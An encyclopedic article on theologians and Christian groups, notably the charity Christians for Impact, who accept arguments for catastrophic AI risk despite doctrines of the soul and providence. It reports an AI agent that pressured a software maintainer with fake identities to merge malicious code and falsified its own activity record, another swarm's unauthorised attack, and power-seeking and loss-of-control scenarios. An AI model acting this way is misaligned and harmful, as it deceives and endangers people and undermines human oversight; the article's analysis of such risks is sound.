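# Religious thinkers and groups who accept catastrophic AI risk arguments

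## The risk argument and the doctrines that seem to oppose it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Computer scientists and philosophers developed most of the arguments for taking it seriously. Some theologians, clergy and faith-based groups have since accepted those arguments, wholly or in part, while also teaching that humans are unique and that no machine could ever be a person.

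Some believers who deny that a machine can be a person ask governments to prevent machines from taking over, even though that denial would seem to give them little reason to fear a takeover. Paolo Benanti is a Franciscan, a professor of moral philosophy and an adviser to the Vatican on AI. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he writes of religious people "who defend the sanctity of the soul" and argues that there is a moral imperative to keep AI from ever becoming humanity's master. Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* reports his view that people must not go on to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people across most cognitive work.

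Some commentators assume that the two outlooks are rivals. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, contrasts the Vatican with American policymakers, whom it describes as fixated on science fiction about a rogue machine. It links the fixation to money from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort does the most good. Benanti does not fit that division, because he advises the Vatican and also opposes superintelligence.

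### The argument in five premises

Most arguments for catastrophic AI risk contain these five claims, and a religious believer can accept or reject each one separately.

1. AI may come to surpass people in most cognitive work.
2. Such systems may pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. People may be unable to stop them.
4. The result could be catastrophe or human extinction.
5. This calls for action now.

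Premise 1 is about capability, meaning what a system can do, whether or not it has experiences or a soul. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work, would nearly satisfy the premise, and superintelligence would satisfy it.

The list resembles a longer argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad (2026) presents in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* in order to argue against it. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful systems that plan and act, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. In his argument, safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the unsafe systems will seek power over people, the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument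 ends with this judgement of how bad the outcome would be, while premise 5 of the list adds a practical demand.

Premise 2 describes a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

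UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a much more serious case from July 2026. Staff at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent (a model working through a task on its own over many steps) took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities to press one of them into approving the code, and, when someone challenged it, edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

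The conditions were unusual because staff had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the misuse filters, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt implied that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. The incident is good evidence for premise 2 but poor evidence for premise 3, because people stopped the agent within about an hour of the first alarm. However, UK AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

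To get from there to a threat against humanity, defenders of the argument usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that this idea runs together three claims of increasing strength: that power would help an agent reach many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. The argument depends on the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) grants that nobody yet has a satisfactory general proof that agents converge on power, but treats this as missing support for the claim, not as evidence against it.

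Some of Thorstad's evidence looks weaker after the July incident. He asked an older model, GPT-4o, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July exercise in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model also frequently concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. A model's correct answers about right and wrong are therefore a poor guide to its conduct. Thorstad's central objection still holds, since cheating at a hacking exercise falls far short of seeking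 control over humanity.

Premise 3 is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. Bengio and colleagues apply the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could cause loss of control on purpose by choosing to release highly autonomous systems. Under any of these definitions, loss of control depends on what people can still do, so it can happen whether or not the machine is a person.

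Experts disagree about premise 4. According to Bengio and colleagues, some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Thorstad mentions a stranger way to reject the premise, which is to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, for instance on the grounds that creating extra happy people does not make the world better. Longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, implies instead that extinction would be far worse than a disaster with survivors. None of these positions is religious, so a believer may reject premise 4 for reasons unrelated to doctrine, such as expecting monitoring to work.

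The best-known endorsement of premise 5 is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It declares that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by then. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the other professions represented, from philosophers and legal scholars to climate scientists, but the list does not include clergy.

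The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short on purpose. Its stated aims are to open up discussion of dangers that people find difficult to raise and to let experts who take those dangers seriously see how many others do. The single sentence includes no probability, policy or account of how extinction would happen. It also leaves open what a mind is, so a person with firm views about the soul could sign it without giving them up.

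### Three doctrines

Judaism and Christianity teach that God made human beings in his own likeness. This doctrine, called the image of God or imago Dei, is the usual basis for belief in human uniqueness in both religions. It seems to contradict premise 1, because if only people bear the image, and the image consists in reason, then a machine that reasons better than people ought to be impossible. The conflict largely depends on equating the image with reason. Some theologians instead locate it in relationship with God, or in the task of ruling the earth on God's behalf, and those readings put no obvious limit on machines.

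Many Christians also hold that the human intellect or soul is not a product of matter, so most Christian writers who discuss AI deny that machines have souls. This seems to conflict with premises 1 and 2 together. On this view, a computer is only matter, so it cannot really think, and without a will it cannot pursue its own aims against its makers.

Official Catholic language can give that impression. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, calls AI "but a pale reflection of humanity" and says it cannot possess "many of the capabilities specific to human life" (quoted in Willison 2025). This doesn't contradict premise 1 if the capabilities are something like understanding or love, considered as inner acts. But if they are results, such as a proof or a military plan, the passage is making a forecast that machines could prove wrong.

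Safety researchers have mostly tried to avoid the argument about inner acts. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could lead to loss of control, including planning, deception and evading oversight. They define each by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats power-seeking the same way. In its example, an AI system managing a company's supply chain gathers resources and keeps its options open because doing so is effective. The system need not "want" power in any human sense. If these definitions hold up, a believer can deny that the machine has a will and still accept premise 2, reading "pursue" as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour.

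A reader who commented on Benanti's essay in Transformer argued that even if people have souls and machines do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so nobody can infer from that difference how capable a machine may become. This is only a reader's comment, but it identifies what the doctrine would need to block premise 1, namely some task that requires a soul and that machines keep failing at.

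The remaining doctrine is that God governs history and its end. It combines providence, which is God's care for and government of the world, with eschatology, the teaching about the end of history, which for many Christians includes the return of Christ. The doctrine appears to contradict premise 4, at least as it applies to extinction, since a machine could hardly end a history whose ending God has already settled. It also seems to remove the urgency from premise 5, because nobody needs to campaign against an outcome that God has ruled out. The conflict is weaker for a catastrophe that leaves survivors, since believers have lived through plagues and world wars without concluding that God had lost control of history.

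All these contradictions are inferred from outlines of the doctrines and may not be real. What particular believers have written, signed and done will test them.

### Degrees of acceptance

"Accepting the argument" can mean several things, and four commitments in particular need separating.

The lightest commitment is to sign a call for caution. A person might sign the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, for example, because they worry about jobs or human dignity, without any view on whether machines could escape control. Accepting that humans could lose control is a larger commitment because it requires treating premises 1 to 3 as real possibilities. Accepting that extinction is possible means accepting premise 4 in its strongest form, and for many believers the doctrine of providence begins to matter at this point. Making the risk a priority means acting on premise 5 by giving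 money, changing careers or using political influence that could have gone to other causes.

People can accept some of these commitments without accepting others. Someone can treat AI risk as a priority while denying that extinction is possible, because they think permanent loss of control would be bad enough, and someone else can grant that extinction is possible but do nothing about it. The 2023 statement describes the risk of extinction as a priority but does not mention loss of control, so a signer might have had in mind a terrorist using AI to design a disease.

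Religious language makes it harder to place people on this scale. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control lapses. In the passage that Willison reproduces, the Vatican warns that humanity may become "enslaved to its own work". That passage is about people who turn to AI as a substitute for God, which is much closer to the passive form. A preacher can warn of slavery to machines without accepting any part of premises 2 and 3.

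Signing a statement is the weakest evidence of a person's views, because signers rarely wrote the text. An essay or sermon in their own words is better evidence of which premises they accept, and a budget or a change of job is the best evidence that they treat the risk as a priority.

### Chronology

- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- Late January 2025: the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* and the first International AI Safety Report appear in the same week, a coincidence that Future of Being Human's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) takes as its subject.
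- October 2025: a public statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- 3 February 2026: the second International AI Safety Report appears, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced.
- 25 May 2026: Pope Leo XIV publishes *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal papal letter on teaching), by the dating of Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone*.
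- 28 July 2026: the UK AI Security Institute discovers that agents in its tests have targeted real people.
- 23 October 2026: the institute publishes its study of why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

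## Christians for Impact, a careers charity that treats AI risk as a cause

Christians for Impact, a small charity that advises Christians on their careers, encourages people to change jobs because of AI risk. It lists AI risk among ten problems worth devoting a Christian's career to, and in its report on the subject it responds to the objection that a machine cannot be dangerous because it has no soul.

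### A Christian branch of effective altruism

The charity grew out of effective altruism and remains part of the movement. Its trustees' report for the year to June 2024 gave its working name as Effective Altruism for Christians (Christians for Impact, 2024), and it now runs a community project under that name. The next year's report lists promoting "the Christian Principles of effective altruism" among the charity's legal purposes (Christians for Impact, 2025). JD Bauman, its founder and director, defines effective altruism in the interview *Beyond Good Intentions* as using evidence and careful reasoning to find the most effective ways to love our neighbours.

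Alexandra Voica, who runs marketing for Christians for Impact, likens it to 80,000 Hours, a secular organisation that gives career advice on similar principles. She describes its audience as ambitious early- and mid-career Christians, and writes that many Christians have never heard of effective altruism or find it cold and calculating. The charity offers mentoring, conferences, a job board and profiles of ten problems: AI risk, global poverty, preventable diseases, missions, policy and politics, climate change, animal cruelty, pandemics, nuclear risk and human trafficking. Voica gives two examples of people who changed course after finding the charity, neither of whom went into AI. One was a pre-medical student who switched to economics, and the other was a graduate who joined a startup and plans to fund effective charities from his earnings.

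In the year to June 2025, 132 people applied for mentoring, 34 more than the year before. A two-day conference in London drew 158 people, and one in Washington drew 84. Justin Welby, the former Archbishop of Canterbury, was a guest at the London conference. The careers website had about 7,000 visitors a month, and Voica later put the figure at about 10,000. She is the charity's first full-time employee, and about 15 people, including the trustees, volunteer.

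Bauman and Brown (2025), in *Advertise Christians for Impact (EA for Christians)*, put the charity's budget at about $200,000 a year, most of it from private donations. Their application won $40,000 for advertising from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. The British accounts for 2024–25 show that one donor gave £80,000 of the £94,642 received, and that the charity passed £60,000 to its American counterpart.

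AI is a modest part of all this. The charity released six videos about problems in 2024–25, none about AI. EA for Christians' blog, *Christ and Counterfactuals*, published posts in 2025 on Pope Francis, Pope Leo XIV and AI, and a guest post on whether atheism inflates people's estimates of doom. A contributor to the AI report has since reviewed Leo's encyclical. The largest step came in 2026, when the charity advertised *For Such a Time as This*, a one-day conference in San Francisco planned for October or November. The programme covers how dangerous AI is and how Christians could reduce the risk through their careers, donations and influence.

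### Stewardship, love and hope

Christians for Impact researched *AI Risk* (2025) in March and April 2025 and describes it as a shallow to moderate investigation. The report applies three tests that effective altruists use to compare causes: importance (how much harm is at stake), neglectedness (how few people are working on the problem) and tractability (how much good further work would do). The charity rates AI risk high on importance because the possible effects are huge and global. It also calls the problem very neglected, citing a 2022 estimate by 80,000 Hours that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. The charity is less confident about tractability. It thinks progress is possible in principle, especially through governance, but finds most approaches uncertain in practice.

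The charity's religious case for action begins with stewardship, the idea that people hold the created world in trust and must answer to God for how they use it. It regards the human ability to make technology as part of God's creation, so this duty covers technology too. The charity also holds that technology is not morally neutral, so the people who build and use AI are accountable for whether it serves humanity in line with God's will.

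This argument gives a Christian a reason to care about AI even without an opinion on extinction. Of the five premises, it supports only the call for action. It doesn't settle how cautious to be. A steward can fail by wasting a good gift as well as by misusing it, and the charity lists new medicines and Bible translation among AI's possible benefits. A Christian who thought the dangers remote could cite stewardship as a reason to build AI faster. The argument doesn't establish how large the risk is, so the charity relies on secular research for that.

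Out of love, Christians should consider everyone AI affects, particularly the vulnerable, and use careful discernment to decide whether a dangerous technology should go ahead at all, whatever the profits. Hope guards against despair, against expecting AI to create a paradise on earth, and against believing that nobody can stop or slow AI development. That last belief matters most for a careers charity, since few people would spend their working lives resisting something they thought inevitable.

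### Motives for building AI

The charity also judges AI developers by their motives. It considers building superhuman AI idolatrous if the aim is to create a god, and it warns that users may come to worship a system whatever its makers intended. It compares hubris in AI development to the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who tried to build a tower to heaven. It condemns developers as reckless if they rush ahead because they want to be humanity's saviour, live forever or put their own group in charge.

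Its most concrete complaint is about people who welcome the replacement of humanity. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called AIs humanity's rightful heirs. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans will not remain the crown of creation and that this is okay. Richard Sutton, another leading researcher, calls succession to AI inevitable and thinks people should not resist it. According to the doctrine of human uniqueness, only people bear God's image, so no successor could make up for losing them, however intelligent. Without that doctrine, someone who agrees with Page could expect AI to take over and deny that this would be a catastrophe.

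Bad motives and dangerous systems are separate problems, though. A humble engineer who loves her neighbours can still train a system that learns the wrong aim. Of the motives on the list, recklessness most clearly affects the size of the risk, because reckless people skip precautions.

### The risks

Christians for Impact sorts the dangers into seven groups and rates the severity of each. It attaches a religious concern to most of them.

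| Risk | Severity | Christian concern |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Moderate to high | Systems may pick up values that contradict Christian teaching |
| Violent and oppressive use | High to catastrophic | Authoritarian governments may persecute Christians more effectively |
| Highly destructive technologies | High to catastrophic | Technology that brings more death is against God's will |
| Epistemic and cultural harm | Moderate to high | AI companions may draw people away from God and each other; systems may spread false teaching |
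| Uneven distribution of benefits | High to very high | God hates injustice |
| Loss of control | High to catastrophic | None given |
| Mixed, such as a chaotic race between states | High to catastrophic | None given |

Christians for Impact discusses loss of control, the danger closest to the standard argument for catastrophic AI risk, in entirely secular terms. It draws on the first International AI Safety Report and covers both passive and active loss of control. It attributes the passive form partly to competition, since companies and governments that keep people in charge of decisions may fall behind rivals that don't. The active form requires a system to both have dangerous abilities and use them.

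An AI system might use them because someone told it to. In 2023 somebody set up ChaosGPT, a crude agent with the goal of destroying humanity, which the charity calls more of a joke than a threat. Or the system might have learned the wrong lesson in training, like a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only while people are watching.

The charity quotes other people's probability estimates, from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, put it at 2.13%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The two groups put the chance of extinction at 3% and 0.38%, respectively. The charity treats extinction as a possibility that many experts take seriously, but says that none of its listed risks depends on it, so Christians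 who believe God would not allow extinction can still accept those risks.

### Whether danger requires a soul

Some Christians object that machines cannot be conscious or have souls. The charity calls this mostly irrelevant to the risks. Its reply has six steps:

1. The risks depend on what AI systems do.
2. A system could do those things without experiences or a soul, so lacking them would not make it safe.
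3. The objection therefore matters only if some dangerous ability requires consciousness or a soul.
4. That requirement is controversial and does not seem to follow directly from Christian theology.
5. Today's systems, assuming they have no souls, already hold humanlike conversations, write programs and poetry, and answer PhD-level science questions. Those abilities, at least, do not seem to require a soul.
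6. Some risks would remain even without human-level general intelligence. A system might be superhuman in one dangerous field, or weaker systems might harm society through wide use.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. A virus can kill millions of people without having a mind. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes a similar argument without theology. It suggests that asking whether AIs "really" have goals isn't much help. It makes sense to say that a self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination if that helps people predict what the car will do.

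Many of the figures supporting step 5 are now out of date, and newer ones strengthen it. In early 2025 the best models scored just over 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, where human experts averaged 69.7%. Models passed 90% before the end of that year. The charity thought AI would very likely win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2030, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The charity also reported that models could finish tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. As of late 2026, the leading models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

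The list of things AI did badly is also out of date, and this matters more for the argument. In spring 2025 the charity said AI systems were not very good at planning and tended to do poorly with open-ended goals in real environments. A system would need both abilities to escape human control, so a believer could have argued then that these abilities required a soul. But in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents launched an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, an AI development platform, according to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*. In the British AI Security Institute's exercise the same month, an agent invented false identities to pressure a stranger. If this kind of planning requires a soul, then either these agents had souls or they were dangerous without really planning.

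Step 4 is the weakest. The charity offers little support for it, and a belief that doesn't follow directly from theology can still be reasonable for a Christian, for instance because it follows from theology combined with a philosophical account of the mind. Affinity (2024), a network of British evangelical churches, reviews different views of the soul and treats them as relevant to whether anyone could replicate a human mind. This variety supports the charity's claim that theology gives no single answer, but a Christian who holds one of those views may still have good reason to think that general intelligence needs an immaterial mind.

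The best case for that position comes from the tradition of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that the intellect does not work through a bodily organ. The philosopher James Ross gave the argument a modern form in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). Suppose a calculator has got every sum right so far. Its behaviour fits the rule of addition, but it equally fits a rule that gives the same answers up to some very large number and different answers after that. Nothing physical about the calculator determines which rule it is following, but a person who understands addition means addition and no other rule. On this argument, understanding cannot be purely physical, so a machine made only of matter does not understand anything.

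The believer has to add that general intelligence depends on understanding to reach a conclusion about risk. Someone who understands why a method works can apply it to a problem unlike any they have seen. A machine, on this view, can only rearrange what people with souls have already written. The successes in step 5 would then depend on the understanding of human authors, and machines should start to fail on problems that human writing doesn't cover.

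I think the added claim is where the case breaks down.

The argument about addition concerns what understanding is, but the calculator gets its sums right without understanding them. If a machine can produce the results that understanding would produce, its lack of understanding doesn't make people any safer. The prediction has also held up poorly, since AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. A believer can reply that this still isn't genuine intelligence. That may be true, but then a machine might not need genuine intelligence to take control. Even if some crucial ability is beyond machines, step 6 still applies, because a system without general intelligence might help someone design a pathogen.

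Micah Redding, in *Playing God*, uses Catholic and Orthodox sources to reach a different conclusion. In his reading, classical Christians believe that a truly intelligent mind will tend towards the good, so they would deny the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent being could have any goal. This argument challenges the premise about unintended aims, but not the one about machine capability. It is hard to combine with the claim that machines cannot truly think, because a machine without true intelligence would have no such tendency. One of the objections 80,000 Hours considers is a secular version of the argument, that a truly intelligent system would know not to do harm.

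### Comparison with a secular guide

Much of the charity's report would be familiar to a reader of 80,000 Hours. Both organisations cite the 2023 statement on extinction, and both explain misalignment with a game-playing agent that learned the wrong lesson about a coin. The charity's suggested careers are also the usual ones:

- technical research on making AI systems safe
- governance work in governments, companies, research institutes and auditing firms
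- journalism, advocacy and community building
- management, operations and other support for safety organisations
- information security and AI hardware, two paths it takes directly from 80,000 Hours

It suggests donating as well, and it refers readers to 80,000 Hours for job listings.

The two differ more in how much weight they give the problem. 80,000 Hours has considered AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it decided in early 2025 to put its proactive effort into helping the world handle AGI safely. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports a staff of 50. Its main article on the subject is also newer than the charity's report. The article replaced a mostly theoretical one from 2022 and draws on recent experiments (Qureshi, 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*).

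The charity's religious additions barely change its career advice. It warns that working for an AI company could do significant harm, but it gives a secular reason, that safety work can speed up AI progress. Training models on human feedback, for example, counts as a safety technique and also made ChatGPT possible. The section on motives might lead a reader to refuse to work for anyone who wants AI to succeed humanity, but the charity doesn't advise this. It is also concerned about persecution but doesn't recommend jobs protecting believers from surveillance. The clearest practical addition is an offer to pair readers with a Christian mentor.

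Ozy Brennan, an atheist who writes about effective altruism, thinks Christian beliefs should affect long-term priorities more than they do in *All the Lives You Can Change*, a 2026 book by Bauman and two co-authors. In *Announcing All the Lives You Can Change*, the three promise to test effective altruist ideas against Scripture, prayer and belief in a God at work in history. Brennan's review, *Christians and effective altruism*, argues that the book still arrives at much the same priorities as secular effective altruists. Brennan thinks a Christian should worry less about extinction and more about bad values becoming permanent and people gradually losing power. Brennan also thinks alignment should look easier to a Christian, because if morality is a fact about the universe, the right goals for an AI differ in kind from the wrong ones.

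The point about alignment is weak because the existence of moral truth does not make a machine follow it, and Christians teach that people who know the moral law still break it. Brennan's point about priorities is stronger, although it applies less to the charity's AI report, which covers bad values becoming permanent and the gradual loss of power. The charity does not argue on Christian grounds that these risks deserve more attention than rogue systems. If it did, it might send fewer people into technical research and more into the institutions that decide how much to hand over to machines.

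## Whether a believer can expect human extinction

Christians who recite the creeds say that Christ will come again to judge "the living and the dead". If some people are alive when he comes, humanity cannot have died out before then, and his coming ends history. That seems to leave no time when humans could go extinct, so a Christian who warned of extinction would be either saying something false or doubting what the creeds promise.

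In *Is AI the end of the world?*, an article for the British Christian charity CARE, Wells writes that he expects the world to end by God's command, not through a machine, so he sees no need to fear an accidental apocalypse. The United Church of God's *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Mankind?* grants that people could annihilate themselves, but adds that God will not let them do it completely.

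An atheist who grew up Catholic gives the fullest version of the objection in a comment under *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, a Catholic priest's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter cites the creeds, St Paul's statement that those "who are alive, who are left" will meet the Lord together with the risen dead, and Christ's promise that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. The commenter concludes that nobody can take extinction seriously without giving up the centre of the Christian faith.

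These texts would all still be true if only a single congregation survived, so they are compatible with the death of nearly everyone. They are also compatible with people losing control to machines, although a Christian would expect that to last only until Christ's return.

### Replies to the objection

Christians for Impact considers two forms of the objection, that God would not allow any AI catastrophe and that he would not allow extinction. Not all of its four replies work against both forms.

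One argument that God might allow human extinction is that God has allowed terrible things before, such as the world wars, the Spanish flu and the bubonic plague, which killed tens of millions of people. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks God prevents every large disaster, but it doesn't settle the question of extinction, because all those disasters left survivors. Even the flood in Genesis spares one family, and a believer could take this history as evidence that God limits how bad disasters get.

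The charity also suggests that God may prevent disasters through human effort, as he several times saved the Israelites through human leaders. A believer who is confident of rescue may then be one of the people meant to carry it out. But if the outcome is certain, it is hard to see what difference one person's effort makes. The charity's San Francisco conference, *For Such a Time as This*, takes its name from a verse in the book of Esther that deals with this problem. Mordecai warns Queen Esther that if she keeps silent, deliverance will reach the Jews from somewhere else, but she and her family will perish. On that model, God has guaranteed that the people will survive, but human choices still determine who acts and who dies.

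In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), written at the University of Zurich, the philosopher Stefan Riedener argues from the theology of Thomas Aquinas. Christians believe that God rules over what happens on the roads, yet they should stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Riedener sees no reason to treat extinction differently. Dominic Roser, a fellow contributor to the book for which Riedener wrote the paper, suggests that Christianity justifies giving up some control. Riedener replies that if this means checking one's brakes half as often as an atheist, the position is unstable, because trust in God would justify either full caution or none.

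The comparison with road accidents is incomplete, because few Christians think God has promised to prevent those, but many think he has promised that humanity will last until Christ returns. Riedener therefore turns to scripture. After the flood, God promises never again to destroy all life by water, which leaves other means open. In Revelation 20 the nations gather for war shortly before earth and heaven vanish, and Riedener takes this as a sign that people could bring about their own extinction. That reading is hard to sustain. He cites verses 8 and 11, but in verse 9 fire from heaven consumes the attackers while they surround the camp of God's people, so God ends the war while the people in the camp are still alive.

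The charity also replies that humanity might set off an extinction event and that Christ's return would then interrupt it, "in a sense resulting in Doomsday nevertheless". This has some support in Matthew, where Jesus says that nobody would survive the last days if God did not cut them short. A believer who accepts this reply can keep the traditional teaching and still take literally a warning that machines might try to kill everyone and be able to do it.

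However, if a disaster would bring Christ's return forward, a believer might wonder why anyone should prevent it. Christians pray for that return, and Wells ends his article with the prayer "Come, Lord Jesus". The best answer is in the second letter of Peter, which explains that God is waiting patiently because he wants everyone to have time to repent. A disaster that ended history early would take that time away. Whoever caused it would also have to answer for everyone it killed before Christ returned.

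### A disaster with survivors

Christians for Impact's remaining reply is that the scenarios people describe as extinction risks could have extremely bad results without killing everyone, and that this is reason enough to act. This is the strongest of the four replies because it holds whatever God has promised about survival. A believer who accepts those scenarios but rules out extinction has to assign its probability to other outcomes, either attacks that fail or disasters with survivors. Such a believer might reasonably expect more disasters with survivors than a secular researcher does.

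Suppose a believer rules out human extinction but gives a 5% probability to an AI disaster that kills a third of the world's 8.3 billion people, or about 2.77 billion. The expected toll, which is the number of deaths multiplied by the probability of the disaster, is about 138 million. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4% would lower the expected toll by about 28 million. That is enough to make AI risk a priority, provided somebody knows how to reduce it.

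The believer's calculation leaves out the weight that longtermists give to future generations. Riedener sets out the longtermists' arithmetic. If humanity survives another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years, 100 million billion people are still to come. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is therefore worth about a billion lives. For the believer in the example, the same reduction in the chance of the disaster is worth about 28 lives. The believer has good reason to pay for work that will probably help people now living, and far less reason to pay for work that is unlikely to succeed and whose main benefit is that more people might one day be born.

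A believer who counts future people as longtermists do can ignore them only if completely certain that humanity won't go extinct. Suppose the believer admits one chance in a million of having misread scripture, and would put extinction at 1% in that case. On Riedener's figures, the expected loss of future people is again about a billion, roughly seven times the 138 million. Many Christians would reject counting future people this way, though. Riedener himself suspects that Christian charity is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people.

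### The possibility that humanity fails

The priest's essay goes further than the charity does, arguing that humanity might die out before Christ returns. It appeared on the forum in November 2022 as *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk*. The author, posting as Peter Wyg, describes himself as a priest working on a doctorate in theology at Durham. He is almost certainly Fr Peter Wygnanski, a theology doctoral student whose Durham University *Staff profile* lists a 2024 article on protecting humanity's future.

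Wygnanski argues that humanity has had the power to annihilate itself since the first atomic test in July 1945, and he counts unaligned AI among the newer forms of that power. Earlier generations could do almost nothing to change how long humanity would last, so for believers, trust alone made sense. Now that people's choices matter, he argues, believers have to combine trust in God with responsibility for the future, as someone already does who trusts God and also looks after their health.

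He then argues that the date of the end is not fixed, following Christopher Hays and colleagues, whose book *When the Son of Man Didn't Come* collects evidence that early Christians thought human conduct could hasten or delay the end. In the second century, Justin Martyr wrote that God was holding back the destruction of the world because of the Christians in it. A little later, Tertullian prayed for the end to be delayed.

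Catholics believe that a person can fail, through their own fault, to become what God made them to be. Wygnanski suggests that humanity might fail in the same way, and that Christians are presumptuous when they assume it will last until some appointed moment. He also rejects the idea that Christ would return just in time to stop a man-made extinction. He argues that God's plan depends on people succeeding, and that the end of history is not a "safety net" for when they fail.

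Evidence that the date of the end is open doesn't show that a believer can expect human extinction. Someone who prays for the end to be delayed still expects it to come while people are alive. God could leave the date open and still guarantee that somebody will be alive when it comes.

Wygnanski answered the first objection by arguing that theologians have long found ways to reconcile providence with an individual's freedom to fail, and that people of profound faith still look both ways before crossing the road. The atheist commenter rejects this analogy between an individual's fate and humanity's. Scripture teaches that some individuals will be lost, the commenter argues, so theologians ask how that can be true. But scripture also teaches that Christ will judge the living, so anyone who asks whether humanity might die out first is asking whether scripture might be wrong.

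The commenter has the stronger argument. For the proposal to work, Wygnanski would need to show that the promise that humanity will survive was conditional. Some prophecies are conditional, such as the one in the book of Jonah, where God announces the destruction of Nineveh but relents when its people repent. But a broken promise of survival would be much harder to explain than a withdrawn threat.

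One of Wygnanski's own arguments also counts against his position. God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, and Wygnanski wonders whether Christians might now take this literally, since there are at least two trillion galaxies. Another commenter, an Anglo-Catholic, calculates that the promise means 300 billion trillion descendants, more than the Earth could ever support. A literal promise on that scale would be one more reason to think extinction can't happen, at least for a very long time.

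Even so, Wygnanski is not the only Catholic cleric to treat extinction as a real danger. Catholic Outlook's *Vatican Meeting on “The End of the World”* reports that Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, as president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, blamed humanity for the present threat of extinction. In a message to the meeting, the pope wrote that hope does not mean "waiting with resignation".

### What extinction would cost

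For Wygnanski, extinction would cut short the church's work and humanity's life with God. Trillions of people could still be born, each with a vocation. He expects a long future to bring new saints, more forgiven sinners, deeper theology, and perhaps kinds of prayer nobody has yet imagined. St Peter could not have foreseen the basilica that stands where he died, and the early church could not have imagined Duruflé's motets. Wygnanski acknowledges that he is adapting the secular philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about humanity's lost potential in similar terms. His account keeps much of the longtermist concern for future people and adds the possibility that they could know God.

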